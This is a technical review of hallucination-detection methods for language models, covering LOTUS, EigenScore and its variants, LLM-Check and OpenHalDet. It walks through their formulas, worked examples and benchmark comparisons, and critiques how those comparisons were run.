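LOTUS also needs less storage. For the 99,600 TriviaQA answers of one model, its inputs take 29 to 33 gigabytes. ACT-ViT's inputs take 106 to 122 gigabytes with 20 token positions and 532 to 608 with the usual 100. The LOTUS figure matches the size of the three summaries before the Tucker step. Once the matrices $U_L$ and $U_F$ are fixed, a user could keep only the 896 final numbers per answer, which would take about 0.2 gigabytes for all the answers.

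### Nine layers or one

In Sharma and colleagues' tests on TyDiQA with Qwen, combining layers seems to raise LOTUS's AUROC by 1.1 points. Probes on single layers from 15 to 23 average 86.8, while the full method scores 87.9.

These numbers aren't comparable. Each single-layer probe uses logistic regression on 64 features derived from the maxima, with five-fold cross-validation. The full method uses a random forest on 896 features, and its score is an average over five random splits. The test sets in those splits also include every question the model never answered correctly. And 86.8 is an average over nine layers, some of them poor choices. The best of these single-layer probes scores 88.2, or 89.0 with the percentile summary, both higher than the full method's 87.9.

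A fairer test in an appendix applies PCA to the same three summaries from just one layer, keeps 896 features, and uses the same random forest and kind of split as LOTUS. Another version averages the nine layers first, and both versions still read every token.

| Detector | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, nine layers | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
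| Best single layer | 88.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| Average of the nine layers | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 80.9 |
| ACT-ViT, all layers | 85.4 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 79.4 |

The best single layer beats LOTUS in two of the four settings and loses in the other two, and the average difference is 0.1 points. The researchers don't explain how they chose that layer. If they used the test data to choose it, its score is slightly too high, but the comparison still doesn't suggest that nine layers are much better than one. In another appendix, replacing the nine layers with a single learned combination of them lowered LOTUS's score by only 0.4 points on average across the same four settings.

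A probe that reads nine layers still requires choosing which nine. With Llama, moving the nine-layer window changed the AUROC by up to 3.7 points on TruthfulQA and 6.2 on TyDiQA. Layers 3 to 11 did better than the standard 15 to 23 on both datasets.

Keeping the order of the tokens didn't help much either. Sharma and colleagues divided each answer into two, four or eight stretches and summarised each one separately. With LOTUS's own summaries, this raised the AUROC by at most 0.4 points, and using eight stretches usually lowered it.

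The single-layer detector also equals or beats ACT-ViT in all four settings, by up to 3.7 points, even though ACT-ViT uses every layer and keeps the tokens in order. On these small datasets, a good summary of one layer's tokens and a suitable classifier helped more than access to the rest of the grid. But the researchers did not test the same random forest on a single token from a single layer, so their results don't show how much the other tokens contributed.

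## How do eigenvalue scores turn several sampled answers into one number?

The best-known eigenvalue score is EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE*. It summarizes the spread of several answers' hidden states in one number. Because it compares the answers only with one another, a wrong answer that the model repeats every time scores as low as a correct answer repeated just as consistently.

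### The calculation

Chen and colleagues compute EigenScore in five steps:

1. The model answers the question K = 10 times. It picks each token at random from its five most likely candidates, at a temperature of 0.5.
2. For each answer, they record the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. This vector of D features is the answer's embedding.
3. They centre each embedding by subtracting the average of its own D features.
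4. They form a K × K matrix in which each entry is the dot product of two centred embeddings.
5. They add a small number α = 0.001, the regulariser, to the diagonal, and average the logarithms of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues.

In symbols, let $Z$ be the D × K matrix with one embedding per column, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of D ones. Then

$$J = I_D - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

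where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I_K$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the embeddings lies along one direction. Ten nearly identical embeddings share a single direction, which gives one large eigenvalue and nine tiny ones. Embeddings that differ occupy more directions, so more of the eigenvalues are well above zero.

Centring a covariance matrix of several answers normally means subtracting the average answer, which leaves only the differences between them. Chen and colleagues instead subtract one number from each embedding, so whatever the answers have in common stays in the matrix and mostly ends up in the largest eigenvalue. This isn't just a slip of notation, because the same formula appears in Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), *HIDE and Seek*, and the same calculation appears in a public software library, LM-Polygraph's *Source code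 for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*.

EigenScore depends on the length of the embeddings as well as the angles between them. Doubling every embedding multiplies every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ by four, which raises the score even though the answers agree as much as before.

### Volume and entropy

Without the regulariser, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. Adding an answer multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between the new embedding and the closest combination of the earlier ones. A new answer far from the others therefore increases the volume, while an exact copy of an earlier answer reduces it to zero. The calculation needs a regulariser because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

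Chen and colleagues justify the score differently, through differential entropy, which extends the usual measure of uncertainty to continuous quantities. For a D-dimensional normal distribution with covariance matrix $C$, it is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C + \tfrac{D}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

so a larger log-determinant means more uncertainty. *Semantic Volume* (2025) uses the same formula to justify a similar score.

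The matrix $C$ in this formula is D × D, whereas EigenScore uses a K × K matrix. That difference turns out to be harmless. Writing $Y = JZ$ for the centred embeddings, a standard identity gives

$$\log\det(YY^\top + \alpha I_D) = \log\det(Y^\top Y + \alpha I_K) + (D-K)\log\alpha$$

The last term is the same for every question, so the small matrix ranks questions exactly as the large one would.

The missing centring is a bigger problem for the entropy argument, because $YY^\top$ isn't a covariance matrix unless the average answer is subtracted first. Ten answers also span at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions, so the regulariser alone determines the value in all the others. It seems safer to treat EigenScore as a volume than as an estimate of entropy.

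### An example with three answers

Take three embeddings of length 1, each pair with the same cosine similarity $r$, and suppose that each embedding's features already average zero, so that centring changes nothing. The matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r & r \\ r & 1 & r \\ r & r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues $1+2r$, $1-r$ and $1-r$. The first corresponds to the direction the three embeddings share, and the other two measure how the embeddings differ. With α = 0.001 and $r$ = 0.99, the regularised eigenvalues are 2.981, 0.011 and 0.011. Their natural logarithms are 1.09, −4.51 and −4.51, which average −2.64. With $r$ = 0.5, the regularised eigenvalues are 2.001, 0.501 and 0.501, and the average of their logarithms is −0.23.

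The table repeats the calculation for other similarities and other regularisers.

| Regulariser | Identical (r = 1) | r = 0.999 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.5 | Perpendicular (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −8.84 | −4.24 | −2.71 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | −4.24 | −3.78 | −2.64 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.16 | −1.15 | −1.10 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

The regulariser has little effect when the answers are far apart, but it limits how low the score can go when they are nearly identical. With the smallest regulariser, moving from identical answers to a similarity of 0.99 raises the score by 6.1, while moving from 0.99 to 0.5 raises it by only 2.5. With a regulariser of 0.1, the same two steps raise it by 0.06 and 1.0. In effect, the regulariser sets the scale below which differences between answers have little effect on the score.

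### Repeated answers and reworded answers

Three copies of any answer score −4.24 in this example, whether the answer is right or wrong. The same problem occurs with real answers. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, and every sample correctly said "electors". When they asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, every sample said the Detroit Red Wings, although the reference answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both sets of answers scored −2.63. Only scores above the threshold of −1.74 counted as errors, so EigenScore classified both answers as correct. The average log-probability of the tokens was also almost the same in the two cases, so this measure of the model's confidence wouldn't have distinguished them either.

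Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) state in *UMPIRE* that their related score doesn't target errors of this kind. It targets confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that vary from sample to sample because the model lacks the knowledge.

The eigenvalues that Chen and colleagues print for their examples show another weakness. In every example, the number of eigenvalues above the floor of 0.001 equals the number of different wordings among the ten answers. Two answers with exactly the same tokens have the same hidden states, so the second adds no volume, but an answer that expresses the same meaning in different words does add some.

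This can reverse the expected order of scores. When asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model gave 1969 in nine of ten answers, but it used six different wordings, and the score was −1.59. When asked who said "have you no sense of decency", it named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy four times and Stalin once, in five wordings. That question scored lower, at −1.85, although the answers disagreed much more. EigenScore still classified both questions correctly, because 1969 was wrong (the reference answer was "from 1967 onwards") and Joseph Welch was right. But it classified the first correctly largely because the model had phrased the same year in several ways.

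A score that responds only to meaning would need embeddings that ignore wording. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes the ideal case, where answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings and answers with different meanings have perpendicular ones. The number of non-zero eigenvalues then equals the number of distinct meanings, and each of these eigenvalues equals the number of answers that share one meaning. Real embeddings are noisier, so its method uses a classifier trained on the full list of eigenvalues instead of a fixed formula.

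Even in the ideal case, EigenScore mainly counts meanings and depends little on how common each one is. With unit-length embeddings and a regulariser of 0.001, ten identical answers score −5.99, a split of nine to one scores −5.31, and an even split scores −5.20. One different answer raises the score by 0.68, but four more raise it by only another 0.10. For most purposes, an even split should be much more worrying than one different answer.

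### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues tried to address repeated wrong answers with feature clipping, which limits extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer. They had noticed that this layer often contains some very large features, and that questions with many of them tended to produce the same wrong answer each time. For example, when asked who sang on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model repeatedly answered Freddie Mercury instead of Clare Torry, with an average of 15 extreme features.

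Clipping replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range:

$$\text{FC}(h) = \min\big(\max(h,\, h_{\min}),\, h_{\max}\big)$$

Each feature has its own limits, which cut off the top 0.2% and the bottom 0.2% of that feature's values in a memory bank. The bank stores the hidden states of 3,000 tokens the model has processed during testing, and new tokens replace old ones.

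Since the embeddings come from the middle layer, clipping a later layer can't change an embedding directly. It changes the next-token probabilities, and so which answers the model samples. If clipping lowers the probability of a wrong answer the model would otherwise repeat, the ten samples will vary more and the score will rise. Consistent with this, clipping also helped a detector that compares only the text of the answers. The improvement was small, though, at most 1.8 AUROC points for any detector.

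The clipping limits need to come from many inputs. When Chen and colleagues computed them from the current input alone, EigenScore's AUROC on conversational questions was 78.1, below the 79.3 it reached without clipping. With limits computed from the memory bank, it was 80.4.

### Differences between implementations

Papers use the name EigenScore for several slightly different calculations, which makes published values hard to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenHalDet* that results for error detectors in general are hard to compare because papers use different models, prompts and sampling settings.

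**Layer and token.** Chen and colleagues found that embeddings from the early and final layers worked much worse than those near the middle, and that the last token worked better than the average over all tokens. LM-Polygraph follows them in using the last token's embedding from a middle layer, as do Lau and colleagues when they run EigenScore as a baseline. Lau and colleagues' own score, UMPIRE, uses the last layer's embedding of the token that marks the end of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 17. Chen and colleagues also call layer 17 the middle of LLaMA-7B in one caption, but their formula gives 16 for a model with 32 layers. The difference may just reflect two ways of counting layers.

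**Number of answers and temperature.** Chen and colleagues use ten answers in their main tests but suggest 20 as the best balance of detection accuracy and computation, because accuracy stopped improving beyond about 15. Cheng and colleagues use 15. The number of answers also shifts the scale of the score, since identical unit-length embeddings score −4.24 with three answers and −5.99 with ten. Temperature affects the score more directly, because many samples are exact copies at a low temperature, while even a model that can answer correctly gives varied answers at a high one. Chen and colleagues saw detection accuracy drop sharply above a temperature of 1.

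The scores in Chen and colleagues' examples match base-10 logarithms, while LM-Polygraph uses natural logarithms. This difference multiplies every score by 2.3 and leaves AUROC unchanged, but their threshold of −1.74 becomes −4.01. Anyone who used −1.74 in LM-Polygraph would miss many errors. For example, the question about the Latin Mass would score −3.66, which is above −4.01 but below −1.74, so it would not be flagged.

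LM-Polygraph keeps the regulariser at 0.001, but Lau and colleagues changed it when they ran EigenScore as a baseline. Unlike changing the base of the logarithm, changing the regulariser can affect which of two questions scores higher, as an example below shows.

*Distance Is All You Need* (2025) uses the name EigenScore for the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the average squared distance between each embedding and the mean embedding. The trace sums the eigenvalues instead of their logarithms, so it needs no regulariser and a few large differences dominate it. The paper presents the trace as a simple stand-in for entropy, but the two can give different results.

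### Effective rank

Two later variants have clear definitions and try to improve on EigenScore. One of them, effective rank, estimates how many different directions the embeddings occupy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, place $m$ embeddings side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the embeddings' dot-product matrix. They then turn these into shares that add up to one and take the exponential of the shares' entropy:

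$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 1 when all the embeddings point the same way, and $m$ when they are perpendicular and equally long. The calculation uses no centring or regulariser, and doubling the length of every embedding doesn't change the result. In the example with three answers, the effective rank is 1.50 at a similarity of 0.99 and 2.83 at 0.5.

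Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers, but this is only roughly right. In the ideal case where different meanings are perpendicular, ten answers split evenly between two meanings give an effective rank of exactly 2, while a nine-to-one split gives 1.75. Three answers with a similarity of 0.99 usually mean the same thing, yet their effective rank is already halfway between 1 and 2.

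The next table compares the scores on four sets of three unit-length embeddings. Embeddings of "paraphrases" have a pairwise similarity of 0.9, and those of "unrelated" answers are perpendicular.

| Three answers | EigenScore, α = 0.001 | EigenScore, α = 0.1 | Effective rank | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical answers | −4.24 | −1.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two identical answers and an unrelated one | −2.07 | −0.49 | 1.97 | 0.44 |
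| Three paraphrases | −1.19 | −0.72 | 2.18 | 0.07 |
| Three unrelated answers | 0.00 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

Effective rank and EigenScore with its usual regulariser both rate three paraphrases as more uncertain than a real disagreement. The trace and EigenScore with the larger regulariser give the opposite order. The example exaggerates the contrast, because the hidden states of unrelated answers are rarely perpendicular, but the same pattern appears in the questions about the Latin Mass and Joseph Welch. A larger regulariser might therefore help on short answers, where exact copies are common.

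Wang and colleagues also combined layers, taking embeddings from five layers of each of ten answers to form a matrix with 50 columns. The resulting score mixes disagreement between answers with ordinary changes from layer to layer, because the same answer has a different hidden state at each layer. In their tests, even a single answer read at three consecutive layers had an effective rank of about 1.9. They found no consistent gain from using five layers instead of one.

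### Adding the model's own probabilities

The other variant, UMPIRE, combines the volume of the embeddings with the model's confidence in each answer. Lau and colleagues designed it for models that take images, audio or video as well as text. They first scale each embedding to length 1, which removes EigenScore's dependence on length. If $\Phi$ holds the scaled embeddings as rows and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to answer $i$, the score is

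$$V = \frac{1}{2K}\log\det(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I_K) + \frac{w}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)$$

The first term is essentially half an EigenScore, with $\epsilon$ as the regulariser. The second estimates the chance that two independently sampled answers would not match word for word. It can be high even when the ten samples happen to agree, if the model gave each of them a low probability. Lau and colleagues set the weight $w$ without labels, so that the two terms contribute about equally on a typical question.

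They added the second term partly because EigenScore makes little use of the input. In one test, they kept a model's answers to questions about images, removed the images and recomputed the hidden states. EigenScore detected errors about equally well with or without the images, while the scores based on probabilities did better with the images.

### LLM-Check: the same calculation within one answer

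Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, apply a similar formula to the tokens of a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any others. They feed the prompt and the answer through the model and collect the hidden states of all $m$ tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix $H$. Their Hidden Score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

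where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$. Unlike EigenScore, it involves no centring, and the formula contains no regulariser. Yeats (2026) describes it as a measure of how diffuse the hidden states are.

The Hidden Score uses almost the same algebra as EigenScore, but the result means something different. In EigenScore, the columns represent different answers to one question, and a large volume means that they disagree. The Hidden Score's columns represent successive tokens of one text, which should differ even when the text is correct. By the same geometry as before, each token adds the logarithm of its squared distance from the closest combination of the earlier tokens. A high score therefore means that each hidden state contains much that the earlier ones don't, which can happen because the text covers many subjects or because it is wrong.

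Sriramanan and colleagues argue that a model often produces the true version of a fact in some of its samples, so its hidden states should react to a false version. That would explain some difference between right and wrong answers, but not why wrong ones would spread out more. With EigenScore, there is a reason to expect more spread among wrong answers, because a model that lacks the information to answer a question will tend to give varied answers.

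The Hidden Score also depends on things unrelated to errors, such as the length of the text. Dividing by $m$ doesn't fully remove this effect. If every pair of tokens had a similarity of 0.5, a 10-token text would score −0.45 and a 100-token text −0.65. The score also includes the prompt's tokens, so with a 90-token prompt and a 10-token answer, nine tenths of the terms in the average come from text that the model didn't write.

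LLM-Check scores the individual answer a user receives. EigenScore gives one number to the whole set of samples, so it can indicate that a question is risky but not which of the ten answers is wrong. Its within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5. LLM-Check can also score text from a model whose activations are unavailable, by running that text through an open model.

The same work proposes an Attention Score, which uses the matrix of attention weights instead of the hidden states. Since no token attends to later ones, the matrix is triangular, and its eigenvalues are the entries on its diagonal, which are each token's attention weight on itself. The score averages the logarithms of these weights over the tokens and combines the results across attention heads. Because this requires no eigenvalue calculation, scoring one example at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds, compared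 with 2.72 seconds for the Hidden Score.

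## How well do eigenvalue scores find errors?

EigenScore finds some errors without labelled answers, but trained probes find many more. In its first tests, it beat other label-free scores on three of four datasets. In two large tests from 2026, it averaged AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.62, about the same as simpler ways of comparing sampled answers and 0.13 to 0.25 below the trained probes. Some of the decline since the first tests comes from how later researchers ran the score, but correcting for this probably wouldn't close the gap with trained probes.

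### The first tests

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, using each model's own answers. For CoQA and SQuAD, the model reads a passage that contains the answer, while for Natural Questions and TriviaQA it answers without a passage. An answer counted as correct if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the reference answer.

The table compares EigenScore with three other scores that also need no labels. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of a single answer. Length-normalised entropy averages that quantity over the sampled answers. Lexical similarity measures the word overlap between pairs of sampled answers. Results are AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the three models.

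| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 62.7 | 66.3 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| SQuAD | 58.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions | 74.6 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| TriviaQA | 83.6 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.0 |

EigenScore did best when the model had a passage to read. On TriviaQA, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore while using only one answer per question. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the length of TriviaQA's answers, which are usually one or two words.

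The table somewhat overstates EigenScore's lead, because the researchers used feature clipping for EigenScore but not for the other scores. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore leads lexical similarity by 5.6 points as reported, by 4.5 if neither score uses clipping, and by 3.8 if both do.

EigenScore's lead also depends on how strictly the researchers label answers. On the same model and dataset, it beat lexical similarity by 0.6 points when an answer needed a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.3 with the reference to count as correct, by 4.2 points when it needed 0.7, and by 6.9 points when it had to match the reference exactly. One possible reason is that strict labelling marks correct answers as wrong when their wording is unusual, and questions that allow many wordings also tend to get a high EigenScore. Some of the measured lead would then come from predicting these labelling mistakes.

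Another comparison on CoQA included semantic entropy, which uses a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. EigenScore scored 6 to 9 points higher. But Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy results from an earlier paper and adopted some of that paper's settings, including five samples instead of ten for the LLaMA models. Under those settings, EigenScore's AUROC with LLaMA-7B was 71.2, compared with 80.4 in the main results.

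### Later tests on the models' own answers

Sharma and colleagues ran EigenScore as a baseline for LOTUS, using ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 47.6 to 71.3. ACT-ViT and LOTUS, both trained on labelled answers, scored between 79.1 and 92.8. HARP, a weaker trained detector that reads only the last layer, also beat EigenScore in all eight combinations.

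The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li and colleagues covers more types of tasks. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions, summarised articles, solved maths problems, wrote code and called software tools, across 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the sampling-based scores used five samples per question. The trained probe in this test is SAPLMA, a small neural network introduced by Azaria and Mitchell. The table gives the average AUROC for each test, multiplied by 100.

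| Detector | Needs labelled answers | Needs extra samples | Sharma and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | Yes | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| EigenScore | No | Yes | 61.4 | 62.4 |
| Lexical similarity | No | Yes | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Length-normalised entropy | No | Yes | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| Perplexity | No | No | 59.3 | 68.2 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | No | – | 75.5 |
| LOTUS | Yes | No | 86.1 | – |

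EigenScore scores about two points higher than semantic entropy in both tests and about two points lower than lexical similarity, which needs only the text of the answers. These results provide no evidence that comparing hidden states works better than comparing words.

OpenHalDet's averages may be slightly too high for the weaker detectors. None of its more than 1,000 AUROCs is below 50, although many are close to it and some should fall below 50 by chance. The researchers probably reversed the scores of any detector that did worse than chance, which a user couldn't do without labels.

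EigenScore still did worse than SAPLMA with a larger model. With Llama-3.3-70B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 72.4 on TriviaQA and 59.0 on TruthfulQA, compared with 87.1 and 81.1 for SAPLMA.

### How much the settings matter

Both later tests departed from the original method. Li and colleagues used the last layer, averaged the hidden states over an answer's saved tokens, and drew five samples. But Chen and colleagues had found that a middle layer, the last token, and more samples work better.

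In at least one case, this version of EigenScore clearly missed information in the samples. On the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, with the two smaller Llama models, EigenScore had AUROCs of 50 and 51, while semantic entropy and lexical similarity had AUROCs between 65 and 69 on the same samples.

Lexical similarity doesn't depend on the choice of layer or token, so it gives a rough estimate of how much that choice lowered EigenScore's results. Between the first tests and OpenHalDet, EigenScore's average fell by 17 points on CoQA, 17 on SQuAD and 7 on TriviaQA, while lexical similarity fell by 10, 8 and 4. Those shared losses must have other causes, such as newer models, fewer samples and different labels. Going back to the middle layer and the last token might recover about the remaining 2 to 9 points, which would still leave EigenScore behind the trained probe on all three datasets.

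The results of Sharma and colleagues have a different problem, because they generated the ten answers by beam search. Beam search keeps several candidate answers at once and extends the most promising ones. The candidates normally all differ, so even a confident model will return ten different wordings. EigenScore is lowest when answers are identical, so beam search probably hides much of the evidence that a model is confident. The trained probes score each answer separately and don't have this problem.

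### Answers that came from a dataset

Two published results for EigenScore look much worse than these, but they are weak evidence of how useful it is. In Aiersilan's study of 4-bit quantised models, its AUROC was between 0.433 and 0.529, while the linear probes always scored at least 0.9. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.565 for it in the paper that introduced LayerMix.

Both studies used the paired-example setting. In Aiersilan's study, EigenScore compared ten continuations that the model wrote from the prompt alone, so the supplied answer had no effect on the score. If each prompt appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, both copies should get the same score except for sampling noise, so the expected AUROC is 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch between the sampled continuations and the supplied answers, and expects sampling methods to do better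 on answers the model wrote itself.

### Repeated errors and questions with several right answers

OpenHalDet includes both TriviaQA, where most questions have one short answer, and TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions that a model may repeat consistently. Comparing EigenScore's results on the two datasets gives a rough measure of how much worse it does when a model makes the same error every time. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the four main models.

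| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 75.3 | 54.7 | 20.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.2 | 57.0 | 16.2 |
| Lexical similarity | 76.8 | 61.1 | 15.7 |
| Perplexity | 82.0 | 62.4 | 19.6 |
| SAPLMA | 86.6 | 78.2 | 8.4 |

All the label-free scores drop much more than the trained probe does, probably in part because of repeated errors. Another reason is that many TruthfulQA questions have several acceptable answers, including "I have no comment", so a model's answers can vary without being wrong. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Together they can even reverse the score. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, Sharma and colleagues got an AUROC of 47.6, which means right answers tended to score slightly higher than wrong ones.

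Different wordings of the same answer can't explain the whole drop, because semantic entropy is designed to group them together and it fell by 16 points too.

Summaries are an extreme case of a task with many valid outputs, since two good one-sentence summaries of an article can mention different facts. On the news-summary dataset XSum, EigenScore scored between 50 and 54 for all four models. SAPLMA scored only between 57 and 67, so these errors are hard to detect with either method. Length may also lower the scores, because averaging over many tokens can dilute a difference in one name or number.

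EigenScore does better on code and maths. Its average over two coding datasets was higher than SAPLMA's for three of the four models, and its average over two maths datasets was between 66 and 82. The maths result makes sense because maths problems usually have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. The coding result is less certain because one of the two datasets, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and only a fifth of them were used for testing.

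Feature clipping was meant to help with repeated errors, but it improved EigenScore's results by only about one point in the first tests. EigenScore is limited because it doesn't compare the answers' hidden states with those of answers to other questions. A trained probe can flag ten identical wrong answers if their hidden states resemble those of earlier errors.

Sharma and colleagues found that wrong answers spread out more than right ones. They compared right and wrong answers across many TyDiQA questions, using effective rank to measure the spread of each group. In layers 15 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 2.0 to 2.2 times higher for wrong answers. When they took one right and one wrong answer from each question, the ratio was still 1.5 to 1.6. But a large difference in spread doesn't show where errors are easiest to detect. The ratio was highest in the token embeddings, before the first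 layer, where a trained probe had an AUROC of only 76.5, about ten points below the average for layers 15 to 23.

Step-by-step reasoning may make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues tested several detectors, including EigenScore and LLM-Check, on models prompted to reason before answering. The models made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect. In a pilot test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science questions, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, while the AUROC of the answer-token probabilities fell from 86.0 to 77.4. Detectors that compare the text of several answers were more robust than those that use internal states, such as LLM-Check. The more advanced detectors also lost their usual advantage over perplexity.

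### One score for ten answers

EigenScore gives every answer to a question the same score, which limits its AUROC even if it ranks the questions perfectly. Suppose a model answers question A correctly 8 times out of 10 and question B correctly 2 times out of 10, and EigenScore is higher for B. The 10 wrong and 10 right answers form 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in 64 pairs, the scores tie in 32 (both answers are to the same question), and the right answer scores higher in 4. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80.

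These ties affect the results of Sharma and colleagues, who used each detector to score all ten answers. Chen and colleagues avoided the ties by evaluating only one main answer per question and using the samples only to compute its score. EigenScore can only get 50 on within-question AUROC, while the trained detectors scored between 68 and 88 in the four settings that Sharma and colleagues tested.

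### The cost of extra answers

Almost all of EigenScore's computing time goes to generating the samples. Chen and colleagues found that clipping features and computing the score took 0.06 seconds per question, and that generating ten answers took less than ten times as long as generating one.

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B. For 100 questions, EigenScore took 434 seconds with five extra answers per question, about 94 times as long as SAPLMA (4.6 seconds) and 96 times as long as perplexity (4.5 seconds). These times seem to leave out generating the original answers, which would take about 87 seconds at the same speed. Including it would bring the totals to roughly 520 seconds for EigenScore and 90 for SAPLMA, so EigenScore would take about six times as long.

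A probe could avoid most of this computation by learning to predict a sampling score from a single answer. Semantic entropy probes, introduced by Kossen and colleagues, predict semantic entropy this way and need extra samples only during training. OpenHalDet includes a detector of this name, with average AUROCs between 62 and 78. But Li and colleagues describe training it directly on labels that mark answers as right or wrong, so these scores don't show how well the original idea works.

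A trained probe could also take the EigenScore as an additional input. The two could complement each other, since EigenScore did relatively well on code and the probe did much better on misconceptions. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this combination.

### When labels are scarce

A trained probe may need few labels to outperform EigenScore. Sharma and colleagues retrained LOTUS on 5% of its training questions, which for Qwen is about 25 questions from TruthfulQA and 11 from TyDiQA, with ten labelled answers per question. It had an AUROC of 77.1 on TruthfulQA and 74.1 on TyDiQA, compared with 56.2 and 63.5 for EigenScore. But lexical similarity, which uses no labels, reached 72.9 on TyDiQA.

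In OpenHalDet's timing experiment, however, EigenScore averaged 73.1 and SAPLMA only 58.3. The experiment used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training the SAPLMA probe and 20 for testing. The small test sets make these averages very noisy, but a neural network that reads thousands of features could easily overfit 60 examples. LOTUS's label-free compression probably gives it an advantage when there are so few training examples.

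A label-free score is therefore most useful for a new task with no labelled answers, or with too few errors to train on. Even then, EigenScore isn't the obvious first choice, because perplexity averaged 77.3 in the same timing experiment without needing extra answers, and lexical similarity doesn't need access to hidden states. EigenScore makes most sense when a system already samples several short answers, for example to take a majority vote, because the score then adds almost no computation.

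## When is a gain from aggregation only overfitting or a faulty comparison?

An aggregated probe can beat a single-position probe because it reads more hidden states, or because the researchers fitted, chose or tested the two probes differently. In published experiments, reducing overfitting has by itself raised a probe's AUROC by 2 to 10 points, and putting answers to the same question in both the training and test data has raised it by up to 13 points. Picking the best of many probes on the test data usually adds less than two points, but many gains from aggregation are no larger than that.

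### More features than answers

A feature that has nothing to do with errors will still match some of the training labels by chance. In ordinary linear regression, D such features explain on average about D/n of the variation in n labels. With 4,000 training answers, 400 useless features would explain about 10% of the variation, and 4,000 would explain all of it without the probe having learned anything about errors. Concatenating 32 layers gives a probe 32 times as many features that can match the labels by chance. Regularisation limits this overfitting by keeping the weights small.

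Lee and colleagues measured how much the fitting method matters when the input stays the same. They used paired examples from three models and three datasets. The simplest method computes the average hidden state of the wrong answers and that of the right answers, and scores each new answer along the line between them:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \delta^\top h$$

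Lee and colleagues use the mean shift, δ, which is the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. Computing it takes only two averages, so it hardly overfits, and it reached an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, a probe on the rest scored 0.499, which they take as evidence that detection depends on it. This result is less informative than it looks, because removing the direction gives right and wrong answers the same average and leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by.

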